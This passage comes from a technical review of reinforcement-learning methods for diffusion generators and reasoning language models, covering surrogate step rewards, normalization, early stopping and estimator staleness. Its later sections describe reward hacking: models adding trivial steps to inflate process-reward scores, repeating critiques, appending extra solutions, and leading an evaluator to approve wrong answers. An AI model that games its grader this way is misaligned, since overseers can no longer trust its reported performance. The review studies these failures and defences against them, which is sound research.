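5. Subtract the mean of all gains in the group, over all runs and steps, and divide by their standard deviation.
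6. Use the result as the advantage of that step in a GRPO update.

Savani and colleagues call step 5 joint normalization. The alternative is to normalize the gains separately at each step. The invented gains below show the difference for two runs.

| | Gain | Advantage, joint | Advantage, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, run 1 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 1 |
| Early step, run 2 | 0.30 | 0.41 | −1 |
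| Late step, run 1 | 0.02 | −1.03 | −1 |
| Late step, run 2 | 0.06 | −0.83 | 1 |

Separate normalization gives the tiny difference between late gains as much weight as the large difference between early gains, while joint normalization preserves their relative sizes. In measurements on 256 prompts, gains were largest early and shrank towards the end, so joint normalization concentrates training on the early steps, which settle the composition. The model learned faster with joint normalization, but both methods ended with similar rewards.

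With joint normalization, a step can raise the reward and still have a negative advantage, as both late steps in the table do. The paper's explanation that steps get positive reinforcement when they raise the reward is therefore not literally true in this case. The common offset at each step acts as a baseline, so it shouldn't change the average update, but it adds noise.

Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and tested it on GenEval. Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence, and setting guidance to 1.0 turns it off.

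| Guidance | Before training | Flow-GRPO | Stepwise-Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The new method made no difference without guidance. With guidance, it improved counting from 0.64 to 0.70, positions from 0.24 to 0.29 and pictures of two objects from 0.82 to 0.85, and matched Flow-GRPO in the other three categories. Because a lead of 0.03 between two trained models is small, random variation in training may explain part of it.

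The evidence is stronger for learning speed. The method earned more reward per training round in all four settings the paper compares, and reached a higher final reward in three of them. It also stayed stable in two experiments where Flow-GRPO broke down, one that trained the generator to render readable text and one that used a large vision-language model as the grader.

Each round takes longer than with Flow-GRPO because the method has to finish and score an image from every intermediate state. According to the paper's timing data, a round took 1.8 times as long for PickScore, 2.4 times for the vision-language grader and 3.8 times for ImageReward. The paper reports that the method needs two to three times fewer rounds and saves 20% to 40% of the total time. These figures are inconsistent for ImageReward, where saving any time would require more than 3.8 times fewer rounds.

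In a longer run, with GenEval itself as the reward, the model reached 0.87 after 400 GPU hours. The paper compares this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. But the original Flow-GRPO experiments reached 0.95 on the same benchmark and generator, so the comparison doesn't show that step gains lead to a better final model.

Flow-GRPO's random sampler leaves visible noise in the images, which makes the reward model's scores less reliable. Savani and colleagues replaced it with one modelled on DDIM that adds randomness but keeps the total noise at the level the generator was trained on. Both methods improved with this sampler, and the generator still learned faster with step gains.

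The evidence on the number of substeps is contradictory. According to the main text, one to three substeps give noisy estimates that degrade training, while six to ten add computation for little benefit. The appendix compares two, five and eight substeps and reports similar results for all three, both per round and per GPU hour, so two may be enough.

### Does the sum of gains justify the update?

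The gains of a run add up to the final reward minus the score of the initial noise, so Savani and colleagues argue that maximizing the gains is equivalent to maximizing the total improvement. Because the runs share their initial noise, ranking them by this sum is the same as ranking them by final reward. But the update credits each step only with its own gain, which is the case λ = 0. In the example with a and b, it therefore favors b, even though the gains after a have the larger sum.

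To justify ignoring later gains, the paper uses submodularity, a mathematical form of diminishing returns. A reward is submodular if an addition never helps more later than it would have helped earlier, and monotone if an addition never hurts. If a reward has both properties, a greedy policy, which always takes the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total when choosing a fixed number of items. This is the best-known of the classic guarantees for greedy choice, which *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends to decisions under uncertainty.

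In *Adaptive Submodular Policy Optimization*, Kveton, Rao and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to policy gradients. They justify an update that treats each action as affecting only its immediate reward, and prove that training converges to the best greedy policy. This guarantee is still weaker than the baseline form's, because the best greedy policy may not be the best policy overall.

Savani and colleagues say they do not formally verify submodularity. They point to the shrinking gains as a sign of it, but this is weak evidence, since gains could shrink simply because less noise remains to be removed at each step. Testing for submodularity would require comparing the effect of the same change made early and late. The paper's examples of scores that dip and recover also fit poorly with a monotone reward, although the theory can allow dips in single runs if the expected gain is never negative.

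Image generation may have increasing rather than diminishing returns, because an early step that makes room for a second object may add nothing to the score until a later step draws the object. The later step then gets all the credit. The same problem arose in MRT with reasoning that sets up an equation before the model can state the answer.

A better justification may be that the five-substep finish approximates the value. If the surrogate equaled the true value, the step gain would be exactly the change in value, and the update would be correct without assuming submodularity. The early step that makes room for an object would then raise the score at once, since the finished picture would usually contain the object. The strength of this justification depends on how well a coarse deterministic finish predicts the random sampler's average result, and especially on whether it ranks competing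 next states correctly, neither of which the paper measures.

The paper does report a test meant to credit each step for later gains, with λ = 0.95 (the paper calls this factor γ). Over 10 steps, the weights fall only to 0.63, so this should be close to the baseline form. The test gave no significant improvement, but the printed formula adds the gains in the wrong direction. Because t counts down during generation, the terms g_{t+1}, g_{t+2} and so on belong to earlier, noisier steps. Those gains are fixed before the current action, so they act only as a baseline. If the code follows the formula, the experiment didn't test credit for later gains, and its result doesn't show whether they matter.

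*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also splits the reward of a run into marginal gains, but uses them to build an unbiased gradient estimate that works for general rewards.

### Giving noisy states their true final reward

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, avoid surrogate scores altogether. Their method, P-GRAFT, trains on partial generations but judges each one by the final reward it actually led to:

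1. Generate a batch of images with the original model, and save the noisy state of each run at a chosen step.
2. Score the finished images and select the best, for example 10 out of 100.
3. Train a copy of the model to produce the saved noisy states of the selected runs, using the ordinary diffusion loss.
4. To make a new image, use the trained copy down to the chosen noise level and the original model for the rest.

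A version called GRAFT trains on the selected finished images instead, and uses the trained model for every step.

Like a critic's training labels, these rewards are noisy but correct on average. Suppose the noisy states a and b from the earlier example occur equally often, and the method keeps only runs that succeed. The kept runs contain a and b in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so the share of a rises from 50% to 57%. If the method instead kept each run with a probability equal to its surrogate score, the share of a would fall to 37.5%.

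Selecting the top runs in a batch slightly changes the target. It favors states whose completions often rank highly, and these may not be the states with the highest average reward. The same distinction arose when each prefix was given the label of its whole text.

Anil and colleagues explain the choice of step as a trade-off between bias and variance. They prove that the expected variance of the final reward given the state never falls as the noise increases. They measured this variance in an experiment with generated molecules by completing the generation from each state 100 times, with a reward of 1 for a stable molecule and 0 otherwise.

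| Share of steps still to run | Variance of the final reward | Variance explained by the state |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.134 | 0% |
| Three quarters | 0.133 | 1% |
| Half | 0.131 | 2% |
| One quarter | 0.085 | 37% |

The third column takes the variance at the start as the total.

The bias in this trade-off is how far the trained network falls short of the distribution it should learn, not an error in the reward. This distribution is close to a simple bell curve near full noise but complicated for finished images. Anil and colleagues measure the distance between the function the network must learn and its counterpart for pure noise. They prove that the total distance over noise levels above t is at most e^(−2t) / (1 − e^(−2t)) times the total below t. This factor is 0.16 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 2. A function close to a simple one should be easier to learn, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

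The results support an intermediate choice. For Stable Diffusion 2 trained on GenAI-Bench, the table shows the VQAScore of the generated images on a scale of 0 to 100. VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and it was also the reward in training. For the other experiment, the table shows the percentage of molecules that were stable.

| Training | Steps left to the original model | Prompt match | Stable molecules |
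|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.9 | 90.5 |
| GRAFT | None | 70.5 | 90.8 |
| P-GRAFT | One quarter | 71.9 | 92.6 |
| P-GRAFT | Half | 71.0 | 90.5 |
| P-GRAFT | Three quarters | 69.5 | |

On molecules, P-GRAFT gained nothing when it trained on states from the halfway point, as expected if those states explain only 2% of the variance. It gained about two points when it trained on states with a quarter of the steps left. GRAFT gained almost nothing on molecules, even though it trained on nine times as many samples, which fits the argument that the last steps are hard to learn. On images, the policy-gradient method DDPO scored 65.7, below the untrained model, and further tuning didn't help much. Training only the late steps also worked much worse than training the early ones.

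If the final reward doesn't depend on the noisy state, selection is random and the model's output distribution stays the same. Uninformative labels therefore waste computation but don't systematically teach the model the wrong preference. At the other extreme, where the noisy state fully determines the reward, P-GRAFT and GRAFT have the same target distribution. The tradeoff is that P-GRAFT must finish every training image, so it saves no computation on generation, unlike methods that stop runs early.

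### Where practical updates lose the guarantee

The baseline proof assumes that the update averages over the generator's own actions and keeps every term. Common training methods break these assumptions in several ways.

**Clipping.** PPO and GRPO often make several updates on one batch of runs. They compute the ratio ρ between an action's current probability and its probability when the run was generated, and use

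min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where A is the advantage and clipping limits the ratio to a narrow range. Once ρ exceeds 1+ε, an action with a positive advantage gets no further push, but one with a negative advantage still does. The sign of A now matters, and a baseline can change it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and action b has become 30% more likely. With the surrogate as the baseline, b's average advantage is +0.2, and a term with this advantage has no effect. With the true value as the baseline it is −0.1, and the update pushes b back down. A poor baseline can therefore bias clipped training. On the first update after generation, every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing, so the proof still applies.

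**Group centering.** GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, which includes the reward of the output being judged. This breaks the rule that a baseline can't depend on the action, but the effect is mild. If the G outputs are independent, then

r_i − group mean = (1 − 1/G) · (r_i − mean of the other outputs).

Subtracting the group's mean reward from each output's reward only shrinks the average update, by one eighth in a group of eight, because the mean of the other outputs' rewards is a valid baseline. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits each output's advantage, because an exceptional reward raises the standard deviation too. In a group of eight, the advantage can never exceed 2.65, however high the reward. If only two rewards are possible, this division only changes how much weight each prompt gets, but with more than two it can change which outputs the update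 reinforces.

EGSPO-SA leaves most steps out of its update, so the result is an approximation even with a perfect baseline. Because it keeps the steps where the model is least certain, the baseline term for those steps also no longer has to average to zero. The uncertainty at a step is known before the model acts, but whether the step ranks among the most uncertain also depends on later steps, which the action can influence. Choosing steps at random, independently of the run, would keep the baseline term's average at zero, and rescaling could make up for the missing steps on average. But in the earlier GSM8K comparison, random steps matched the full update much less closely than the most uncertain ones did.

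## How surrogate rewards mislead training

There are two ways training can raise a surrogate reward without improving the generator's outputs. In reward hacking, the final reward also rises, but the outputs get worse by the standard that reward should measure. Training on full rollouts would have the same problem, because the flaw is in the grader. In a surrogate-only gain, which training on full rollouts would avoid, the estimates for partial generations rise but the final reward of the finished outputs does not.

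To distinguish surrogate errors from reward model errors, researchers could train two copies of a generator with the same reward model, one on surrogate scores and the other on scores of finished outputs. They would then score finished outputs from both copies with the reward model and have people judge them. If the surrogate-trained copy has high surrogate scores but a lower final reward than the other copy, its gain is limited to the surrogate score. If both copies earn high final rewards but people dislike their outputs, the error is in the reward model.

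The copies should be compared at equal compute to see whether the surrogate is worth using. They should also be compared at equal final reward to see whether the surrogate makes hacking worse, since one copy may reach the same reward with worse outputs.

### Hacking that also occurs with finished images

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) came close to this comparison in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They trained Flux on the preference model HPSv2.1 with several methods, including ReFL, which trains on guesses made late in generation, DanceGRPO, which scores finished images, and the paper's own Direct-Align and SRPO. Annotators then rated the resulting images for 500 prompts.

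| Training | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Rated excellent overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.678 | 5.3% | |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL and DanceGRPO reached almost the same final reward, but annotators preferred the untrained model's images to those from either method. Most of this decline therefore looks like reward hacking rather than a gain in the surrogate reward alone. The comparison is imperfect because DanceGRPO used 30 times as much compute and a different kind of update.

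SRPO changes the reward by scoring each image against two versions of the prompt, one with words for a wanted quality such as realism and one with words for an unwanted quality, and training on the difference. A bias that raises both scores equally cancels out. After training, the HPSv2.1 score was the same as before, but more than five times as many images earned the top rating. Correcting the reward helped far more here than estimating it at more noise levels, as Direct-Align does.

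Chen and colleagues describe a form of hacking they call preference mode collapse, in which the generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images. To measure it, they wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular identities, styles, layouts or lighting. Training Flux using Flow-GRPO, with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, raised its HPSv2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.663 to 0.517 and its coverage of the requested art styles from 0.179 to 0.044. Some prompts for different people produced nearly identical faces. Flow-GRPO scores finished images, so this collapse is also hacking of the final reward.

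Their remedy, D²-Align, changes the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that HPSv2.1 compares with a similar list for the image:

1. Freeze the generator and learn a vector b that raises the score of its images when added to the prompt's embedding e.
2. Form e₊ and e₋ by adding b to e and subtracting it, then rescaling both to length 1.
3. Replace e with e₋ + 1.5·(e₊ − e₋), which is roughly e + 2b.
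4. Train the generator on the new score while keeping b fixed.

Step 1 uses no human judgments and no measure of diversity, so it is not obvious why it should correct a bias. A plausible explanation is that b captures features common to the frozen generator's images, so later training rewards the generator for keeping them, which slows its drift towards a single style. With D²-Align, HPSv2.1 rose to 0.343, GenEval fell only to 0.636, and style coverage reached 0.253, higher than before training.

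### Better guesses, unchanged images

When a method scores predicted clean images, the generator produces both the guess and the finished picture. Training can then improve the guess alone.

In the earlier one-pixel example, the guess from a noisy pixel of 0.5 was 0.44, and a deterministic sampler always finished at 1. Suppose the reward is the pixel's value. If training lowers the predicted noise at this step from 0.297 to 0.147, the guess rises to 0.64 and the surrogate reward rises by 0.2. The finished pixel is still 1, because later steps already brought it there before training, so the network has only learned to move its guess toward 1 sooner.

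If training improved only the guesses, their scores at a fixed step would rise while the scores of finished images stayed level. Shen and colleagues' results do not show this pattern, since ReFL also raised the final reward. The method's design creates this risk, but its size in practice remains uncertain. A similar effect occurs in text, where DiSPO favors words that are safe to fill in together.

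One defence is to use a frozen copy of the generator to predict the finished image, so that the generator being trained cannot raise its score by changing how it predicts. However, the frozen copy predicts how the old generator would finish the image, which becomes less relevant as training proceeds.

### Polishing the last steps

ReFL trains on late steps, when the layout is mostly fixed, so the update can change color and texture but can barely change the composition. A likely sign of this is that the preference score rises while the score for object counts and positions stays flat or falls.

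Shen and colleagues argue that training only on late steps makes hacking worse because the generator overfits to the reward model's biases. They report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to images with overexposed areas. The results in their table only weakly support the argument. Direct-Align, which also trains on early steps, kept slightly more of the GenEval score than ReFL and earned slightly more top ratings, but its final reward was also lower. DanceGRPO scores finished images and lost the most on GenEval, so late training can't be the only cause.

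### Sharper guesses from known noise

Direct-Align makes training on early steps possible by starting from an image that is already clean:

1. Take a clean image x₀ and add known noise ε, which gives x_t = α·x₀ + σ·ε.
2. Let the generator predict the noise, ε_θ.
3. Remove a small part of the noise, Δσ, using the prediction, and remove the rest using the known noise.
4. Score the result, and run the gradient back through the prediction.

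The recovered image is

x̂₀ = (x_t − Δσ·ε_θ − (σ − Δσ)·ε) / α.

Inserting the formula for x_t gives

x̂₀ = x₀ + (Δσ/α)·(ε − ε_θ).

The ordinary guess is the same expression with Δσ = σ, so using known noise shrinks the error to Δσ/σ of its usual size. Shen and colleagues illustrate the method at 95% noise, with weights of 0.075 and 0.025 on the model's prediction. If the weight is Δσ, a value of 0.025 leaves less than 3% of the usual error.

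Chen and colleagues cite Direct-Align as a source of their noise technique, so their code may use the known noise in the same way. That may resolve the earlier puzzle about D²-Align's printed formula.

In the pixel example, with α = 0.6, σ = 0.8 and Δσ = 0.08, the sharper estimate for a noisy pixel of 0.5 is 0.94 if the clean pixel was 1 and −0.86 if it was −1. The estimates differ because they use the known noise, which together with the noisy pixel determines the clean one. The resulting score is mostly the reward of an image chosen in advance, so it cannot be used to predict what the generator would make from that noisy pixel or to rank unfinished candidates.

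The gradient is still useful because it shows how a small change in the prediction would affect the score of a sharp picture, so the reward model does not have to score a blurry one. But it does not account for how the change would affect later steps, so training can improve the estimated image more than the finished one.

The noisy states also differ from those the generator visits. If a diffusion model is perfectly trained, adding noise to its outputs gives the same distribution of noisy images that its random sampler passes through. But an imperfect model can make mistakes early in generation that never appear in noised clean images. Training on known noise then doesn't teach the model to recover from those mistakes, and reward training may widen the mismatch.

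### Early steps that get the wrong credit

A step can lower the surrogate score and still lead to a better output. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) finds that the ranking of noisy intermediate images does not always match the ranking of the finished ones, with either an aesthetic score or ImageReward. An update that credits each step only with its own gain in score will penalize a step that lowers the score, even if that step improves the final output, as in the earlier example where the update favored the worse of two actions.

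If the surrogate reward were misleading training, its dips within a run would become rarer as training proceeds, while the final reward stalls. Rarer dips alone are not enough evidence, since they could also mean that the generator makes fewer mistakes. To test whether the dips are misleading, one could finish several images from states just after a dip and compare their average final reward with that of images finished from the competing states.

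Two papers from 2026 object to the opposite practice of giving every step the final reward. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that early steps have little connection with this reward, and that repeating it encourages shortcuts. But copying the final reward to every step does not change the objective. The baseline proof implies that the updates are still correct on average, and the weak connection only makes individual updates noisier. Their argument therefore better supports the claim that this practice slows learning than the claim that it encourages reward hacking.

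Their method, SGPO, gives each stage of generation its own aim:

- Early steps earn a reward of λ_t·‖x_t − x_T‖², which grows with the distance from the initial noise x_T. The weight λ_t rises as the image becomes clearer.
- Middle steps earn the final reward, with an added incentive for variety.
- Late steps learn to converge stably, without further pursuit of the preference reward.

The method sets the boundaries by tracking the signal-to-noise ratio and the CLIP scores of successive guesses. The reward for early steps is a risky surrogate because an image can move far from its initial noise in a useless direction. This reward also lacks the form that guarantees reward shaping will leave the best policy unchanged.

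Yan and colleagues report 26.7% better quality on average and 36.7% faster convergence. They also report that SGPO did best on fidelity, diversity and richness among methods compared at the same aesthetic score, which was the training reward. This comparison is a suitable test for reward hacking, but it provides little evidence about gains that appear only in the surrogate reward.

In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead leave some steps out of training. Their method, AdaScope, starts training at the step where the CLIP scores of successive guesses begin to change steadily and stops where the guesses' rewards level off. On average, it trained from about step 5 to 32. The table compares four training methods with and without AdaScope on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each when the aesthetic score reached 7. Higher LPIPS means more varied images.

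| Method | Hours, alone | Hours, with AdaScope | LPIPS, alone | LPIPS, with AdaScope | ImageReward, alone | ImageReward, with AdaScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 5.2 | 0.581 | 0.672 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 7.0 | 0.623 | 0.674 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 13.5 | 0.620 | 0.665 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| TDPO | 9.5 | 4.4 | 0.412 | 0.604 | −0.47 | 0.07 |

At the same training reward, AdaScope gave more variety in all four cases and a higher ImageReward in three. It therefore seems to reduce hacking of the final reward. These methods compute that reward on finished images and use the surrogate only to choose which steps to train.

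AdaScope skips both the earliest and the latest steps, so these results do not show which omission helps. The test prompts named simple animals, so layout probably mattered little. Skipping early steps could do more harm for prompts about counts and positions.

### Stopping runs that would have recovered

A rule that stops weak runs early may also stop those that start slowly or correct themselves later. If training then treats them as failures, the model learns to avoid such paths. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, give the clearest measurements of this error. Their method trains a reasoning model with PPO and decides after every token whether to stop:

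1. Compute the regret of the token, log π(most likely token) − log π(chosen token).
2. Subtract the recent average regret and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Update a running score z, which is 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new result.
4. Stop if z is greater than β·max(V, 0.2), where V is the critic's estimate of the final reward.
5. Give the stopped run a reward of −1.

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and the model samples one with a probability of 0.03, the regret is 3.0. About 90% of the weight in z falls on the last 22 tokens, so z detects short stretches of unlikely words, even though Li and colleagues call it cumulative. Such a stretch can come from an error or from the start of a correction. A high V raises the threshold, which protects some unusual but promising runs. The method also adjusts β to stop about 25% of runs.

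Li and colleagues let the stopped runs continue to see how they would have ended, but excluded the extra text from the update. On average, 2.7% met the stopping rule but would have been correct, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of all runs or only of correct ones. If it is a share of all runs, and the rule stops 25% of them, about one stopped run in nine would have succeeded.

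The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, and the number of tokens generated in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, every run finished | 45.3% | 1,072 |
| ESPO | 46.3% | 839 |
| Random stopping at the same rate | 42.4% | 856 |
| Stopping on regret alone | 44.8% | 1,087 |
| Stopping on the critic's estimate alone | 44.0% | 1,090 |
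| ESPO without the penalty of −1 | 43.7% | 902 |

Random stopping lowered accuracy by 2.9 points compared with finishing every run, which is the best evidence here that counting unfinished runs as failures can harm training. With ESPO's more selective rule, any harm was small enough that the overall result still improved. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so repeated training runs would make these differences more certain.

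The 2.7% figure could also understate the problem. If training taught the model to avoid slow starts, few such runs would remain for the rule to stop by mistake, and the measured error rate would look low. A large effect is less likely because the model's runs would have been about as long as under PPO without stopping, and its choice of tokens stayed more varied. Counting self-corrections in finished runs from both models would test this more directly.

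Gholipour and colleagues point out that cutting runs short can give a correct update for a changed objective, but generally not for the original one. This difference in objective matters most when the outcome depends on a late action, as in many agent tasks. It would help explain why early stopping lowered success in most settings of the Precog-RM training experiment.

Some methods limit generation without labelling unfinished runs as failures. According to the survey, Kimi k1.5 stores unfinished runs and resumes them in a later training step. Part of each completed run then comes from an older version of the model, so the method can leave that part out of the update.

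### Estimators that fall behind

An estimator fitted to an older generator goes out of date. Suppose the old generator solved a problem 60% of the time after opening A and 40% after opening B. If training raises its success after B to 80%, an estimator that still relies on the old results will keep favoring A.

Training also tends to move the generator towards states that the estimator overrates, because some surrogate scores are high only where the estimator has seen few similar states. An estimator can therefore have a small average error on old runs and a large one on new runs. To detect this, one can finish a random sample of new runs and track the average difference between their surrogate and final scores. A difference that grows between refits suggests that the estimator is out of date.

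The slower training with a frozen surrogate in TDM-R1 is one example. ESPO shows a related problem at the start of training. When Li and colleagues let the critic stop runs before it had learned to predict the runs' results, accuracy fell from 46.3% to 44.2%.

The problem also affects estimates made before generation begins, such as a prompt's chance of success, which many methods use to choose training prompts. Gholipour and colleagues describe KGPS, which treats old estimates as less certain as the model changes. It needed 83% fewer rollouts than a method that generates groups of rollouts for extra prompts and discards the groups that give no training signal. But this comparison does not show how much of the saving comes from accounting for outdated estimates.

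### Exploiting scores for reasoning steps

If training maximizes the sum of a process reward model's scores for individual steps, the generator can increase its reward by writing more steps. Averaging the scores doesn't remove the problem. If three steps of a wrong solution score 1 and the fourth scores 0, the average is 0.75. Adding six trivial but correct steps that each score 1 raises the average to 0.9, though the solution is still wrong.

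*ScalePRM* (2025) reports such behavior during reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the verdict on the whole solution made up 60%, both the reward and the number of steps kept rising. A different way of using step scores led the model to put the whole solution into a single step. These patterns suggest that only the surrogate reward improved, although a rising step count doesn't by itself show that accuracy failed to improve.

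The paper also describes reward hacking without step scores. When the reward model judged whole solutions but did not enforce a strict answer format, the generator learned to append extra solutions, a problem that finishing every generation before scoring it would not prevent.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a surrogate reward can rise without a better outcome. It trains a model to write critiques, with a process reward for similarity to human critiques and an outcome reward for the final result. Late in training, the responses became very long, and the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model had learned to repeat the same critique. The fix was to have the grader check for repeated arguments before measuring similarity.

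*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models exploited process rewards with nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. It proposes changing the reward with a Clip mechanism, which limits what the model can gain by exploiting the reward model, and a Delta mechanism, which keeps the training objective bounded. Rewarding the gain from each step has a similar effect, because adding steps alone doesn't raise the total gain.

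Agents can show the same pattern with tools. In *Visual Parallel Search*, Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026) added a reward to try to make an image-search agent use its grid-search tool more often. Successful use rose from 9.5% to 21.0%, while accuracy across the saved versions of the agent fell from 71.5% to 64.5%. They caution that the reward may not be the cause, because other parts of the training also changed and they had no matching run without it.

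### Checking a sample against the final reward

Finishing a random sample of runs can reveal when the surrogate reward has risen but final quality has not. With about 100 finished runs, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 400 runs reduce this to 2.5 points. The sample must be random because runs selected by the surrogate give a biased estimate of its accuracy.

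The sample can also correct the update. If each run has a probability q of being finished, one can use

V̂ + (r − V̂)/q

as the reward of a finished run and V̂ as the reward of a stopped one. On average, this equals the final reward r, even if V̂ is wrong. With V̂ = 0.5, r = 0.8 and q = 0.25, the reward is 1.7 a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.8. The drawback is noise, with a standard deviation of 0.52 in this example.

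*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows reward hacking in a language model trained on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's responses. In a long training run, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 10% of prompts prevented the collapse, and so did 1%. This suggests that a few reliable rewards can stabilize training, but the paper did not test this on runs stopped early. In the Precog-RM experiment, always finishing four runs in each group of 16 brought no clear benefit, although the method did not use those four to correct the other runs' rewards, as the formula above does.

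### Adding rewards and limiting change

Adding a second reward helps if the two rewards have different flaws. Chen and colleagues added CLIP to Flow-GRPO's training reward. The model then matched D²-Align's HPSv2.1 score of 0.343 and GenEval score of 0.636, and its style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133. The untrained model's coverage was 0.179, so the second reward prevented only part of the collapse.

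Liang and colleagues found the same limit when they trained on GenEval. Using it alone often led to simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. Adding HPS delayed and reduced this problem, but the shortcuts still returned with long training. They also recommend stopping training early. A second reward also cannot fix a gain that appears only in the surrogate score if both scores come from the same misleading guess.

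Another common defence is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original version, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In theory, this also limits how much the average gap between a fixed surrogate's rewards and the final rewards can change. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most √(2·KL), where KL compares the distributions of whole runs. This limit is 0.1 at a KL of 0.005, but it rises to 1 at a KL of 0.5, which is too loose to be useful.

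*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models, which suggests that the training reward may be wrong. It also resets the reference generator periodically, gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group, and leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. HPSv3 was not used in training.

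| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Same, with a KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity weights | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

At the same GenEval score, GARDO kept much more of the images' quality and variety than unpenalized GRPO. GARDO's HPSv3 score still fell below the starting value, so it reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 score but slowed progress on GenEval.

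It is less clear what the ordinary penalty would achieve with more training. Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without it at similar rewards and saw similar hacking, which suggests that it mainly delays the problem. GARDO improved results at equal reward, which shows that more selective penalties, together with its other changes, can do better. These results all concern final rewards, but one could apply the same idea against surrogate-only gains by ranking partial generations under several independent surrogates and penalizing the generations whose ranks differ most.

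### Giving unreliable scores less influence

One can also reduce a surrogate's weight where it predicts poorly. In the Sudoku experiments with DiSPO and EGSPO-SA, giving early completions less influence helped or did little harm.

Another option is to let a process reward count only if the final result is good. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a version for programming, Posterior-GRPO, which runs the code to decide whether the process reward applies, so convincing reasoning earns no credit if the program fails. The denoising process reward also worked better on Countdown when only answers with positive advantages could receive the bonus. This method needs finished runs, so it improves credit for individual steps but doesn't reduce the amount of generation. It also gives no credit to a promising start that ends in failure.
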